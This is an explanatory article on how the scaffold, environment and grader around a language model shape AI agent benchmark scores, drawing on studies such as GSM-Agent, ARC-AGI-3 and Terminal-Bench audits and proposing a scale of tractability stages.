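# How scaffolds move the line between what AI models can and cannot do in agent benchmarks

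## What a benchmark score for an AI agent measures

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The best-known kind are coding agents, which repair bugs and add features in a code repository; others browse the web, operate office software or play games. Researchers compare agents with benchmarks, which are collections of tasks that each have a fixed check for success. They usually publish the result as one percentage beside the name of a model, but the percentage reflects both the model and the software that carries out its actions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating "the harness and the model working together".

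Four parts produce an agent's benchmark score. The model is the trained network and its reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before answering. The scaffold, which many authors call a "harness", is the software that turns the model into an agent: prompts, tools, memory, control loop and stopping rule. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a repository, a website or a game, along with its limits on time, memory, steps and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The grader is the logic that scores the result. A benchmark always tests a system, meaning one model paired with one scaffold.

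*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, divides the scaffold's work into six jobs: converting raw signals such as terminal output into something the model can use, selecting what enters the model's context (the text it receives at each call), running the loop, translating the model's output into executable operations, storing state and files, and checking or restraining what happens.

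Graders matter too, because an agent's own report of success is poor evidence. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. Graders can also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" one airline problem by finding a loophole in the booking policy that left the customer better off than the expected solution did.

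### One run through the agent loop

Most agents follow a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues described in *ReAct* (2022). The model writes a thought, then an action; software executes the action and appends the result, called an observation, to the context; the cycle repeats. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a general-purpose personal agent, still starts from this loop. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, the context at step t is

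c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

the sequence of observations o and actions a so far. A thought is a special kind of action. It extends the context but leaves the environment untouched, so no observation comes back.

In a small task adapted from Anthropic's guide, a login routine admits users who leave the password field empty, and the grader's tests require it to refuse both an empty password and a null one (a missing value, as opposed to an empty string). The scaffold first assembles the model's context from a system prompt, the bug report and a list of tools. Its developer has already decided whether the model gets a bare command line or dedicated search and editing tools, and whether the prompt advises reproducing the bug first. The model replies that the fault is probably in the authentication folder and includes a search command, which the scaffold must extract. Some scaffolds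 might end the run if the reply is in the wrong format. mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small coding scaffold, adds an error message to the conversation and continues, according to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), and it does the same when a command runs too long.

Suppose the search prints nine hundred lines. The scaffold may pass the model all of them, the first hundred, or a summary, and the line that matters may be number 640. If the model receives that line, it opens the right file, changes a condition and runs the tests. The empty-password test passes, the null-password test fails, and the failure message becomes the next observation. The model then makes a second edit using information that was not in the bug report. On a longer job, the history would eventually exceed the context window, the most text that the model can receive in one call. The scaffold then either deletes the oldest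 part or summarises it, which practitioners call compaction.

The run stops when the model outputs a completion marker or hits a limit on steps or cost, and the grader then runs its tests on the files as the agent left them. A limit that is harmless in one setting can end runs too early in another. Yao and colleagues stopped their agent after seven steps on one set of trivia-style questions and found that more steps did not help. Only 0.84% of the runs that reached a correct answer took seven steps. The login repair would use all seven on a search, a file read, two edits, two test runs and the submission.

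In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) count context construction, tool calls, parsing, retries, summarising and stopping as scaffold decisions. They object that scores are published with the model's name but without these details. They add that the model retains nothing between steps except what the scaffold puts back into its context.

### Static and interactive tasks

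A static task gives the model all the information it needs, and the model answers once. Examples are solving a school mathematics problem and writing a short function from a complete specification. In an interactive task, the agent must act over several steps to obtain information or change a state. The ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks contains both kinds. In the first two versions, the model receives a grid puzzle and returns an answer grid, under the testing policy of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by playing.

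Fixing the login bug is an interactive task because the bug report does not include the code. If the tester pastes the relevant file into the prompt and asks for a patch, it becomes a static task. Whether a problem is interactive therefore depends partly on how the tester presents it.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, offer a formal test based on performance. Let I\* be the highest expected success of any interactive policy, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from the history so far, and let A\* be the highest expected success of any function that answers in a single pass. A task is agentic when

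(I\* − A\*) / I\* > δ,

where δ is a threshold that depends on the task. In words, interaction must account for more than a set share of the best achievable success.

In 2022, Yao and colleagues tested PaLM-540B, a Google language model, on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require two or more Wikipedia passages to answer. They withheld the passages. The model got 29.4% right when it reasoned in writing without search, and 27.4% when it used the ReAct loop with a Wikipedia search tool. The margin is (27.4 − 29.4) / 27.4, or about −0.07, so the questions are not agentic when only these two policies are compared. The experiments also included a majority vote over 21 unaided answers, which scored 33.4%, and a mixed policy that searches first and falls back on the vote when the search runs out of steps, which scored 35.1%. Including these two policies raises the margin to about +0.05 for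 the same model and questions. If 21 answers don't count as a single pass, the unaided score goes back to 29.4% and the margin rises to 0.16.

The two maxima are difficult to apply literally because they range over every conceivable policy and function, including a function that has memorised the correct patch for each bug report. By that standard, hardly any task with a fixed answer would be agentic. In practice, an evaluator has to substitute the best results anyone has obtained with existing models. Kim and colleagues accept this and define "agentic" relative to current capabilities. For example, arithmetic problems could be posed as agentic by supplying a calculator that today's models do not need, and repository repairs that require interaction now may later be solvable with a single answer.

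The estimate can err in either direction. A poor scaffold lowers the measured I\* and makes an interactive task look static, while a careless single-pass prompt lowers the measured A\* and makes a static task look interactive. Where no policy has ever succeeded, the fraction is zero over zero, so the test cannot classify the tasks that a study of capability limits most needs to classify.

### Success as a function of four things

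It helps to write the chance of success with all its arguments showing: p(t, M, S, E) is the probability that model M in scaffold S solves task t in environment E, with the grader counted as part of the task. An ordinary benchmark score is then the average of estimated p over the tasks, for one choice of M, S and E. The solved set is the collection of tasks that clear a stated success rate θ:

Solved(M, S, E; θ) = { t : p(t, M, S, E) ≥ θ }.

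*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, uses a similar construction for models alone. Its "feasible set" contains the problems that a model solves with at least a minimum probability, which excludes those it solves only by lucky guesses. For agents, the set would also have to depend on the scaffold and the environment.

The choice of θ affects which tasks count as solved. A task that a system solves in 75% of attempts counts as solved at θ = 0.7 but not at θ = 0.9. Anthropic calculates that a system with this success rate has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Its chance of at least one success in three attempts is about 98%.

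A failure also does not always reveal something about the system. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating a single failed item as a missing capability, because ambiguous wording, an unstable generation or an error in parsing the answer can also cause a failure. Repeating the test solves only some of these problems. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs, found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to put it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place. According to Anthropic, when a frontier model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, this is most often a sign that the task is broken.

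Whether p separates into a model contribution and a scaffold contribution has to be tested empirically. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts success on each task from an agent's ability, which it splits into those two components. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, adds a term for each pairing of model and scaffold and finds it statistically necessary, though small. This term captures scaffold–model interaction, in which a scaffold helps some models more than others. Without interaction, a better scaffold would raise every model's ability by the same amount and not change their ranking.

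### Three meanings of "can"

"This model can fix the login bug" may mean that the model fixes it with the scaffold being used. That claim can be tested directly, and it is the one that matters to someone about to deploy a particular product.

It may also mean that the model succeeds with the best scaffold anyone has tried. On this reading, a task counts as passed if the model solves it with any of the scaffolds tested, so the set of passed tasks can grow but not shrink as testers add more. Its size depends on the testers' effort, which evaluators call elicitation, as well as on the model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed a public leaderboard that runs models under several scaffolds, recommend fixing the scaffold that people will actually use to forecast typical performance, and taking the best of several to estimate maximum capability.

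In the most generous sense, a model can do a task if it would succeed with some possible scaffold, whether or not anyone has built one. One success is enough to establish this, and no number of failures can refute it. The claim also means little unless there are limits on what a scaffold may contain. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) illustrates this with a scaffold, released by the benchmark's designers, that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. The claim is informative about the model only if it excludes scaffolds that contain the solution, but these are hard to separate from scaffolds that give general help. A list of tools is clearly general help, while a strategy guide for one family of games is harder to classify.

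Researchers' definitions of capability fall at different points along this range. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) is near the generous reading when it separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training. But it also counts a capability as present only if average performance across many prompts stays above a baseline and survives small rewordings. A model that succeeded under one prompt in ten could easily fail that requirement. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* looks instead for stable behaviour over "capability slices", which are groups of similar test items. The phrase "capability stratification" also has no single established definition. It describes how tasks sort into those that the bare model solves, those that need a good scaffold and those that nothing has yet solved.

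### What to hold fixed

One position is that the boundary between solvable and unsolvable tasks moves with the quality of the scaffold, so a score reported without its scaffold does not show where a model's boundary lies. Zhang and colleagues defend a strong version of this position. They write the score as B(M, H), a joint function of model and harness, and argue that the harness often matters more than the model. They reason that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the scaffold determines how soon and in what form the model gets feedback on the mistakes it does make. They restrict the claim to long tasks and models of comparable strength, and say it would be refuted if an experiment that varied both factors under those conditions found more variance between models than between scaffolds.

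The opposing view is that giving every model the same minimal scaffold measures the model itself. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every model got the same five-sentence system prompt and no tools. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the benchmark should not measure "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for it, and notes that people solve the games on first contact, without briefing or external tools. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, has a leaderboard that compares models on equal terms by running each one through mini-SWE-agent with only a command line. Vals AI, an independent evaluator, adopted a similar minimal setup for SWE-bench. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports ARC's reasoning that a simple scaffold exposes a model's shortcomings and makes comparison fairer, but notes that commercial developers instead tune the scaffold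 to each model.

Even a minimal scaffold sets rules for how a model interacts with a benchmark. The five sentences for ARC-AGI-3 include a rule for parsing (the final action in the reply counts) and a rule for memory (the whole reply carries over to the next turn). According to SWE-bench, results from versions 1.x and 2.x of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because 1.x extracts actions from the model's text, while 2.x has the model issue them as tool calls. Zhang and colleagues accept a common scaffold as one valid way to compare models, but point out that any standard includes design choices that interact with the properties of particular models. Defenders of minimal scaffolds can reply that every model at least faces the same conditions, and that a generally capable model should be able to handle a plain interface.

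ARC Prize now publishes results under two labelled conditions. The better score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 62.7% with the common scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own context management. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the first condition measures how models compare through the same interface, while the second measures how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it.

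## Why the same problem gets harder when the model has to act

The login repair requires changing the same condition whether a tester pastes the faulty file into the prompt or leaves an agent to find it. The second version is harder because the agent must also find information, remember what has happened, write actions in a format that software can execute, recover from errors, and know when to stop. The model does part of each of these jobs, and the scaffold does the rest.

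| Job | Scaffold part that supports it | How a scaffold can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Search, browsing and file-reading tools | The tool ranks the relevant document too low or cuts off its output |
| Remembering state | The rule for what enters the context, notes, compaction | Old observations or earlier reasoning disappear |
| Using an action format | Tool definitions and the parser | The parser rejects a sensible decision because of its wording |
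| Recovering from errors | Error messages, retries, the loop itself | The run ends at the first malformed command |
| Knowing when to stop | The stopping rule and instructions about what to check first | The run ends too early, or the agent circles until it hits a limit |

The action format alone can change a model's score substantially. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran seven agent benchmarks through one shared scaffold. For the database tasks in a benchmark called AgentBench, the researchers kept the original tool functions and scoring rule but replaced free-text actions with structured tool calls, in which the model fills in named fields. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 36.7% in the original framework to 63.3%, and the researchers attribute most of the gain to fewer parsing failures. Llama-2-70B rose from 13.0% to 55.5% on the same tasks, but fell from 21.3% to 0.6% on AgentBench's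 card game. Older models like Llama-2-70B were not trained to make tool calls, and the researchers note that their formatting mistakes can cascade until the whole task fails.

Memory is harder for a scaffold to supply. In *InteractiveWorld*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had models guide a simulated person through everyday tasks, using video from the person's point of view. The scaffold gives the model at most 32 frames per turn, the eight most recent and 24 sampled from earlier. When the researchers added a hidden field where the model could write notes for later turns, success at finding lost objects and at warning of mistakes rose by 5 to 15 points for all three models tested. Two of the models got slightly worse at planning, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate at helping blind and low-vision users fell from 30% to 15%. Each category has only about 20 tasks, so one task changes the score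 by about five points. A scaffold can also lose state by discarding the model's reasoning or truncating its history, as happened in ARC-AGI-3.

Errors matter more in a long task because they accumulate. If a task requires n facts and the agent obtains each one independently with probability q, it obtains them all with probability qⁿ. For six facts and q = 0.9, that is 53%. If the agent notices and repairs half of its omissions, q rises to 0.95 and the chance of obtaining all six rises to 74%. Real errors aren't independent, since one misreading often causes the next, but the calculation shows why a helpful error message can raise the chance of success more over six steps than over one.

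In the same experiments, Claude Fable 5.1, the best of twelve models, succeeded in 85% of decision tasks, which often depend on one judgement of a scene. It succeeded in only 20% of guidance tasks, which require tracking a person's progress over many turns. Wang and colleagues conclude that sustaining the loop is the hard part. However, the two categories contain different problems, which may explain some of the gap. To isolate the effect of interaction, an experiment has to present the same problem with and without it.

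### School arithmetic behind a search tool

*GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turns GSM8K, a well-known set of school word problems, into a search task. It separates each problem's question from its premises and turns each premise into a document, such as a receipt or an inventory log. All 32,315 documents, from 7,323 problems, go into one database, and the agent sees only the question. One question asks how much more Kelly paid than Becky in May 1990, and answering it requires six documents covering the two women's purchases, prices and discounts. A search returns the five closest matches, and the agent can page through up to a hundred. The paper also removes the person's name from the text of 30% of the documents, so that searching for a name does not find everything.

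When models receive the documents in the prompt, they solve nearly all the problems. The researchers kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved this way, so its static score is necessarily 100%. They report that GPT-5 loses about 33 points when it has to search, and DeepSeek-V3 loses up to 80 points. Adding these losses to the two models' interactive scores puts their static scores close to 100%.

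The interactive runs used a standard ReAct loop with at most 50 searches. Each score is an average over three runs on a sample of 100 problems.

| Model | Correct | Tool calls per problem | Found every document | Searches that returned to an earlier topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.5% | 13.3 | 53% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 10.0 | 52% | 16.8% |
| Grok-4 | 53.0% | 7.2 | 42% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3% | 2.9 | 25% | 7.3% |
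| Kimi-K2 | 37.4% | 5.4 | 24% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.4% | 0.9 | 8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.5% | 2.1 | 9% | 4.3% |

The sample is too small to show whether o3 or GPT-5 is better, but the spread from 68% to 13% is too large to be chance. The weaker models barely searched. DeepSeek-V3 averaged less than one tool call per problem, although it could do the arithmetic when it had the numbers. o3 found every document in 53% of problems but answered 68% correctly, so in at least 15% of problems it either guessed a missing premise or did not need it.

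Making the models search for longer had mixed results. The researchers prompted several of them to continue whenever they tried to stop. Kimi-K2 went from 5 tool calls per problem to 25 but gained less than three points. Llama-4-Scout doubled its score to 25.5%. Llama-4-Maverick found all the evidence documents in 32% of problems, up from 17%, but its accuracy fell from 20% to 13%.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how they search. They grouped the documents into 250 topics and labelled each search as exploring a new topic, staying on the current one, or revisiting an earlier one. Accuracy correlated strongly with the share of revisits, weakly with exploration, and negatively with staying on the current topic. In the Kelly and Becky problem, o3 first searched the financial records with the word "ledger" and missed the document it needed. It later returned to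 the same topic with different wording and found Becky's discount record.

The paper's own results give some reason to doubt that revisiting causes success. When prompted to keep searching, Kimi-K2 revisited topics in 31.6% of its searches, more often than o3, but still solved only 40% of the problems. A model may revisit a topic productively because it has noticed what is missing, in which case the revisits result from good reasoning.

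The researchers also tested added tools. One made the model write out its thinking. Two others, Explore and Revisit, worked exactly like the ordinary search tool but came with instructions to use them for new and earlier queries, respectively. The Revisit tool raised Qwen3-235B's score from 19.3% to 45.7%, while a prompt to think more raised it to 31.0%. For Kimi-K2, the prompt (46.0%) worked about as well as the Revisit tool (45.6%). With the Revisit tool, Llama-4-Maverick's score dropped from 20.0% to 11.1%, and the share of its answers in the required format dropped from 97% to 25%, probably because the added instructions made it less likely to follow the formatting instruction.

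The quality of the search tool mattered too. The embedding model matches queries to documents, and the researchers call the effect of changing it marginal. But in their figures, o3 fell from 68% to 56% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 38% to 23% with the smallest of the three embedding models. Performance usually improved when the database was smaller. With one sixteenth of the documents, Llama-4-Scout scored 38% and Grok-4 69%. The smaller databases came with smaller sets of problems, so the scores being compared are not for exactly the same problems.

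The main results leave out two models because the scaffold did not suit them. DeepSeek-R1 needed a different tool format, made no successful searches and scored 0.3%. Claude Opus scored 4% because it often asked the user for the missing information, which would be sensible in a conversation, but the test had no user to reply. Neither score shows how well the model can search or do arithmetic.

### Judging evidence and gathering it

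The models tested in GSM-Agent date from 2025, but newer models show the same kind of gap in tasks where the agent changes something. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In a typical case, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge, and the agent must confirm that the charge is a duplicate and eligible for a refund before it pays.

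The researchers tested 100 of these cases in both a static and an interactive form. In the static form, the agent received all the evidence and a proposed action, and judged whether the action was permitted. In the interactive form, it had to gather the evidence, construct the action and submit it. In a plain ReAct scaffold built with the Inspect software, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 95% on the static form and 52% on the interactive one. GLM-5.2 scored 97% and 28% in the same scaffold, and 99% and 33% in ZCode, the scaffold associated with its model family.

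These gaps overstate how much having to gather evidence hurts performance. Every proposed action in the static form was valid, so an agent that always approved would have scored 100%, although the agents did reject all 24 invalid actions in a separate check. The interactive form also required more than a judgement. It counted a correct refund as a failure if the agent issued it before looking up every required fact, so a score of 28% does not mean that 72% of refunds were wrong.

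The researchers then ran a more balanced comparison, with 99 scenarios divided equally between actions to allow, actions to block and actions to defer for lack of evidence. In both the static and interactive forms, the agent received the proposed action and had to return only a decision, so the main remaining difference was whether it had to retrieve the evidence itself. The gaps between static and interactive scores shrank. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored 100% on the static form and 94.9% on the interactive one, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 99.0% and 93.9%, and GLM-5.2 in ZCode scored 94.9% and 81.8%.

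One system, GLM-5.2 with Inspect, did better when it had to act, scoring 73.7% on the static form and 83.8% on the interactive one. But invalid outputs counted as wrong, and it produced 23 of them in the static form and only one in the interactive form. Among its valid outputs, it was right in 73 of 76 static decisions (96%) and 83 of 98 interactive ones (85%), so it did worse when it had to act, which is the usual pattern. Leaving out invalid outputs also shrinks the gap for Claude Opus 5 with Inspect, which scored 94.9% on the static form, with 5 invalid outputs, and 72.7% on the interactive form, with 24. Among its valid outputs, it scored 100% and 96%, so the gap falls from 22 points to four. These corrected figures are only a rough guide, because the scenarios with valid outputs may have been easier. They do suggest that much of what looked like poor judgement in these two systems was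 a failure to answer in the required format.

Agents had more trouble judging when to stop investigating and act than carrying out the action. In the single-action tasks, 37% to 67% of the runs that attempted an action did so before completing the required investigation. When agents completed the investigation first, the action succeeded at least 93% of the time for nine of the ten systems tested, and 83% of the time for the tenth. When the researchers removed a decisive record from 43 cases, the three systems tested on those cases still acted in about half of the runs.

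The scaffold influenced which mistake an agent made. With ZCode, GLM-5.2 failed 66% of the single-action cases by acting too early and 1% by never acting. With Inspect, it failed 29% by acting too early and 37% by never acting. The total failure rates were nearly the same, at 68% and 69%, so an average score would not show the difference in mistakes, which would matter to a company deciding whether to let the agent issue refunds.

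### When acting helps

The experiments so far compare an agent with a model that already has the evidence, so they measure how much performance drops when the model has to gather the evidence itself. Agents often do better than a model with no access to the evidence, and that comparison measures how much tools help.

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict facts about research that became known only after a cutoff date. The questions included which of four papers would gain the most citations, which award tier a paper would reach, and which anonymous paper a professor had written. Models answered either from the prompt alone or as agents that could use a command line and Python to search an offline collection of earlier papers and records, with a limit of 50 messages.

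Averaged over the models, accuracy on the questions about professors rose from near zero to roughly two thirds. Citation forecasts improved by about ten points, and award forecasts barely improved. Predictions of benchmark scores were near the ceiling in both conditions. Across pairs of task and model, the agents gained most where one-shot accuracy was low, and many did worse than the one-shot answer where it was moderate or high.

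Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a score near zero can only rise and a score near 100% can't rise much. The comparison also changes both the information available and the freedom to explore it. Only the agent could see the professors' earlier publications, and without them a model has little basis for matching a professor to an anonymous paper. Pasting those publications into the prompt would separate the two effects. The agents also often used ten to a hundred times as many tokens.

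A fixed workflow is a middle option between a single answer and a free loop. A programmer decides the steps and their order, and the model fills in the contents of each step, as in some pipelines for SWE-bench. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on 19 tasks, using DeepSeek-V3.1 throughout. The workflow and the ReAct loop had the same tools.

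| Task | Fixed workflow | ReAct loop | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about financial data (FinQA) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Jobs in a simulated medical records system (MedAgentBench) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Puzzles about a small table of penguins | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Applying airline rules (RuleArena) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
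| Average of all 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Average cost per 100 examples | $0.70 | $1.66 | $0.44 |

The ReAct loop beat the single call on 11 tasks, lost on 7 and tied on 1. It gained most on tasks where the model needed real tools, such as access to medical records. It trailed the single call most on the financial questions and the penguin puzzles. The researchers found that the loop was often fragile because tool calls failed with syntax or semantic errors.

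The fixed workflow beat the loop on 12 of the 19 tasks and cost less than half as much. The workflow relieves the model of two of its five jobs, since the programmer has already chosen most of the next steps and the stopping point. Its higher score therefore partly reflects the programmer's planning, as well as weeks of tuning, whereas the loop and the single call used a default prompt. When the researchers tuned the single-call prompts by hand, their average rose to 0.56, level with the loop. Much of that improvement came from instructions that described a procedure to follow, without which the average was 0.50.

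Kumar and colleagues then had a stronger model write and improve the workflows. On three tasks, some of the programs it produced never called DeepSeek. They extracted the facts with text patterns, used ordinary code to search for a solution, and scored 97% or more. Like the scores from the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold that replays human moves, these scores don't measure what the model, here DeepSeek, can do.

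### Limits that bind only interactive runs

An agent can fail because its computer doesn't work or because it runs out of turns, even if every decision it makes is reasonable. A model that only has to answer once doesn't have either problem.

*Proof of Time* (Ye et al.) varied the number of messages an agent could exchange with its environment before it had to answer. Raising the limit from 15 to 50 increased Gemini 3 Pro's score from 27.2% to 55.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.9% to 31.0%. It also reversed the order of GPT-5 nano and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 nano led by 21.7% to 16.7% at 15 messages but trailed by 33.9% to 41.2% at 50. The smaller model's early lead came from finishing tasks in fewer messages rather than from being better at them.

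Extra turns do not help every run. Of 1,759 analysed runs, 29% hit the limit without an answer. The researchers used another model to classify the failures, and it labelled more than half of these runs as stuck in repetition without progress. For those agents, a higher limit might only have led to more repetition.

The computer a model works on also limits what it can do, though less visibly. Epoch AI describes a Terminal-Bench task as an instruction, a Docker environment (an isolated, packaged computer system) and a test script. Version 2.0 of the benchmark recommends how much processor capacity and memory each task should have, but evaluators can enforce the recommendation in different ways. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, reports an experiment on how much these differences matter.

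Anthropic ran the benchmark on Google's cloud. According to ZenML, which maintains a database of language-model projects, Anthropic's system treated the resources recommended for each task as both a guaranteed amount and a hard limit. The system can therefore kill a program that briefly exceeds its memory limit, and the agent's work may be lost.

Anthropic tested the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks at six resource levels, which gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) lists as 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 times the recommended amount, and no cap. The score was 6 percentage points higher without a cap than at the strictest level. A gap this large would be unlikely if resources made no difference (p < 0.01). The leading systems on such benchmarks are often only a few points apart.

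Extra memory can raise a score in two ways. First, it can prevent infrastructure errors, which ended 5.8% of runs at the strictest memory limit. gu-log attributes the effect of going from 1 to 3 times the recommended memory to the removal of these errors. Up to that point, more memory makes the test more accurate because fewer runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's decisions. Second, once brief spikes no longer kill programs, further memory lets an agent install a large software library or run several heavy processes at once, where a tighter limit would have forced it to write a leaner solution. The task description is the same, but a different kind of solution can now succeed. In the notation introduced earlier, M and S are fixed while E changes, and the solved set changes with E.

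Run-to-run variation can be about as large as this resource effect. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and found that the score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which pass they chose. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this variation but does not remove the effect of a memory limit, which pushes every run in the same direction.

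Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since changed how they set limits. For version 4.0, they followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with a large surplus of resources and then choosing a level that did not affect the final results. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

Such faults accounted for some of the unsolved tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited that version and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, including unclear instructions, faulty tests and software that had changed since release. After the repairs, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, though the ranking stayed almost the same. Agents solved several tasks that none had solved before, and according to Terminal-Bench (2026), every task in the repaired version had been solved.

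Some tasks depend on the live web, which evaluators cannot control. A page may disappear or a search engine may return different results, and in the log this can look like a mistake by the model. The UniACE framework has an offline mode that replaces live access with saved copies, so that every model can reach the same material. Zhu and colleagues compared matched online and offline runs on tasks that depend heavily on retrieval and found substantial differences in results. They attribute these differences to what evidence the agent could reach and the form it came in, and caution that the comparison does not isolate the effect of a changing web. Repeating the same live test on several dates would measure that effect more directly. With saved copies, an agent that searches in an unusual but sensible way may need a page that nobody saved.

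## Sorting tasks by the least scaffold that solves them

A rejected tool call or a tight memory limit can make a model fail a task that it would otherwise solve, so one failure reveals little about how hard the task is for that model. It is more informative to run the same model on the task with several scaffolds, from the plainest upwards. The least scaffold with which the model succeeds is the task's tractability stage for that model. A scale with five stages covers most cases:

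| Stage | What surrounds the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One call: a prompt goes in and an answer comes out | A tester pastes the login file into the prompt and asks for a patch |
| 2 | Minimal loop: a short program runs the model's commands and returns their output | mini-SWE-agent, with only a command line |
| 3 | General-purpose scaffold: many tools, memory and error recovery for a broad class of work | OpenHands, an open-source platform for software agents |
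| 4 | Scaffold built for the task type: it supplies a procedure, tools or advice for one family of tasks | A pipeline with fixed steps for repairing bugs |
| 5 | Unsolved with every scaffold tried | |

If S₁ to S₄ are the scaffolds chosen to represent the first four stages, the stage of task t is

stage(t) = min { k : p(t, M, S_k, E) ≥ θ },

or 5 if none of the four reaches the threshold θ.

This is a working scale, not an established standard, and placing a scaffold on it takes some judgement. It orders scaffolds by how closely they fit the task, not by how much code they contain. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has about 1.1 million lines of code and mini-SWE-agent has about 100, but much of the extra code is for security, a user interface and plugins. A bug-repair pipeline can be far smaller than Codex and still belong at stage 4.

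A success sets only an upper limit on a task's stage. If a model finishes a task with a specialised scaffold and nobody has tried a minimal loop, the task could belong at stage 2. Stage 5 is also provisional, since someone may later build a better scaffold.

### Ten tasks and four scaffolds

Suppose one model attempts ten tasks with a scaffold from each of the first four stages. The numbers here are invented.

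| Scaffold | Tasks solved | Score | Solved for the first time | Solved at a lower stage but not here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1–3 | 30% | 1–3 | none |
| Minimal loop | 1–5 | 50% | 4, 5 | none |
| General-purpose | 1, 2, 4–7 | 60% | 6, 7 | 3 |
| Built for the task type | 4–9 | 60% | 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 |

Tasks 1 to 3 are at stage 1, tasks 4 and 5 at stage 2, tasks 6 and 7 at stage 3, and tasks 8 and 9 at stage 4. Nothing solves task 10.

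The model solves 90% of these tasks with one scaffold or another, although it scores 60% with both the general-purpose scaffold and the specialised one. Those two scaffolds share only four solved tasks, 4 to 7. Moving from the general-purpose scaffold to the specialised one gains tasks 8 and 9 and loses tasks 1 and 2. Someone who saw only the two scores would probably conclude that the model can do 60% of the tasks and that the specialised scaffold adds nothing.

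If every scaffold also solved the tasks that simpler ones solved, the four scores would be 30, 50, 70 and 90%. The last two scaffolds each score only 60%, which is 10 and 30 points lower, because they fail some of those tasks. A company that deploys one scaffold therefore gets 60% at best. To get 90%, it would need to know which scaffold to use for each task before seeing the result.

The 90% could also be partly luck, because each task gets four attempts. A task that the model solves 30% of the time, whichever scaffold it uses, has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of being solved at least once in four tries. Repeating each run and requiring a success rate of at least θ guards against this.

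### The minimum viable scaffold

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines a related quantity called the "minimum viable scaffold". For a set of tasks T, a model M and a target success rate p, this is the least complex scaffold with which M's success rate on T exceeds p. The paper does not measure it. Doing so would require a way to quantify complexity, and the paper suggests lines of code, the number of tools, the number of structural features, or some weighted combination.

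The minimum viable scaffold applies to a whole set of tasks, while a tractability stage applies to one task. In the invented example, the minimal loop is the minimum viable scaffold for a target of 45%, and the general-purpose scaffold is the minimum for 55%. For a target of 65%, none of the four scaffolds is viable, even though nine of the ten tasks are solvable.

Barbaste and colleagues also suggest how success might depend on the scaffold's complexity. Below some minimum, the agent can't work at all. The first few additions, such as a command line and a way to edit files, raise success steeply. After that, success levels off, and further work on the scaffold improves safety and convenience more than it improves completion rates. They call this roughly concave curve a guiding intuition and a hypothesis to test.

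They cite two results that fit it. mini-SWE-agent reportedly scores above 74% on SWE-bench Verified. Agentic Harness Engineering, a system that revises its own scaffold using records of past runs, started from a bare command line and reached 71.9%. Neither result traces a curve, which would require testing the same model with several scaffolds of increasing complexity. The comparison by Kumar and colleagues comes closer. Their average score still rose from the loop to the fixed workflow, although the workflows were tuned much more than the loop.

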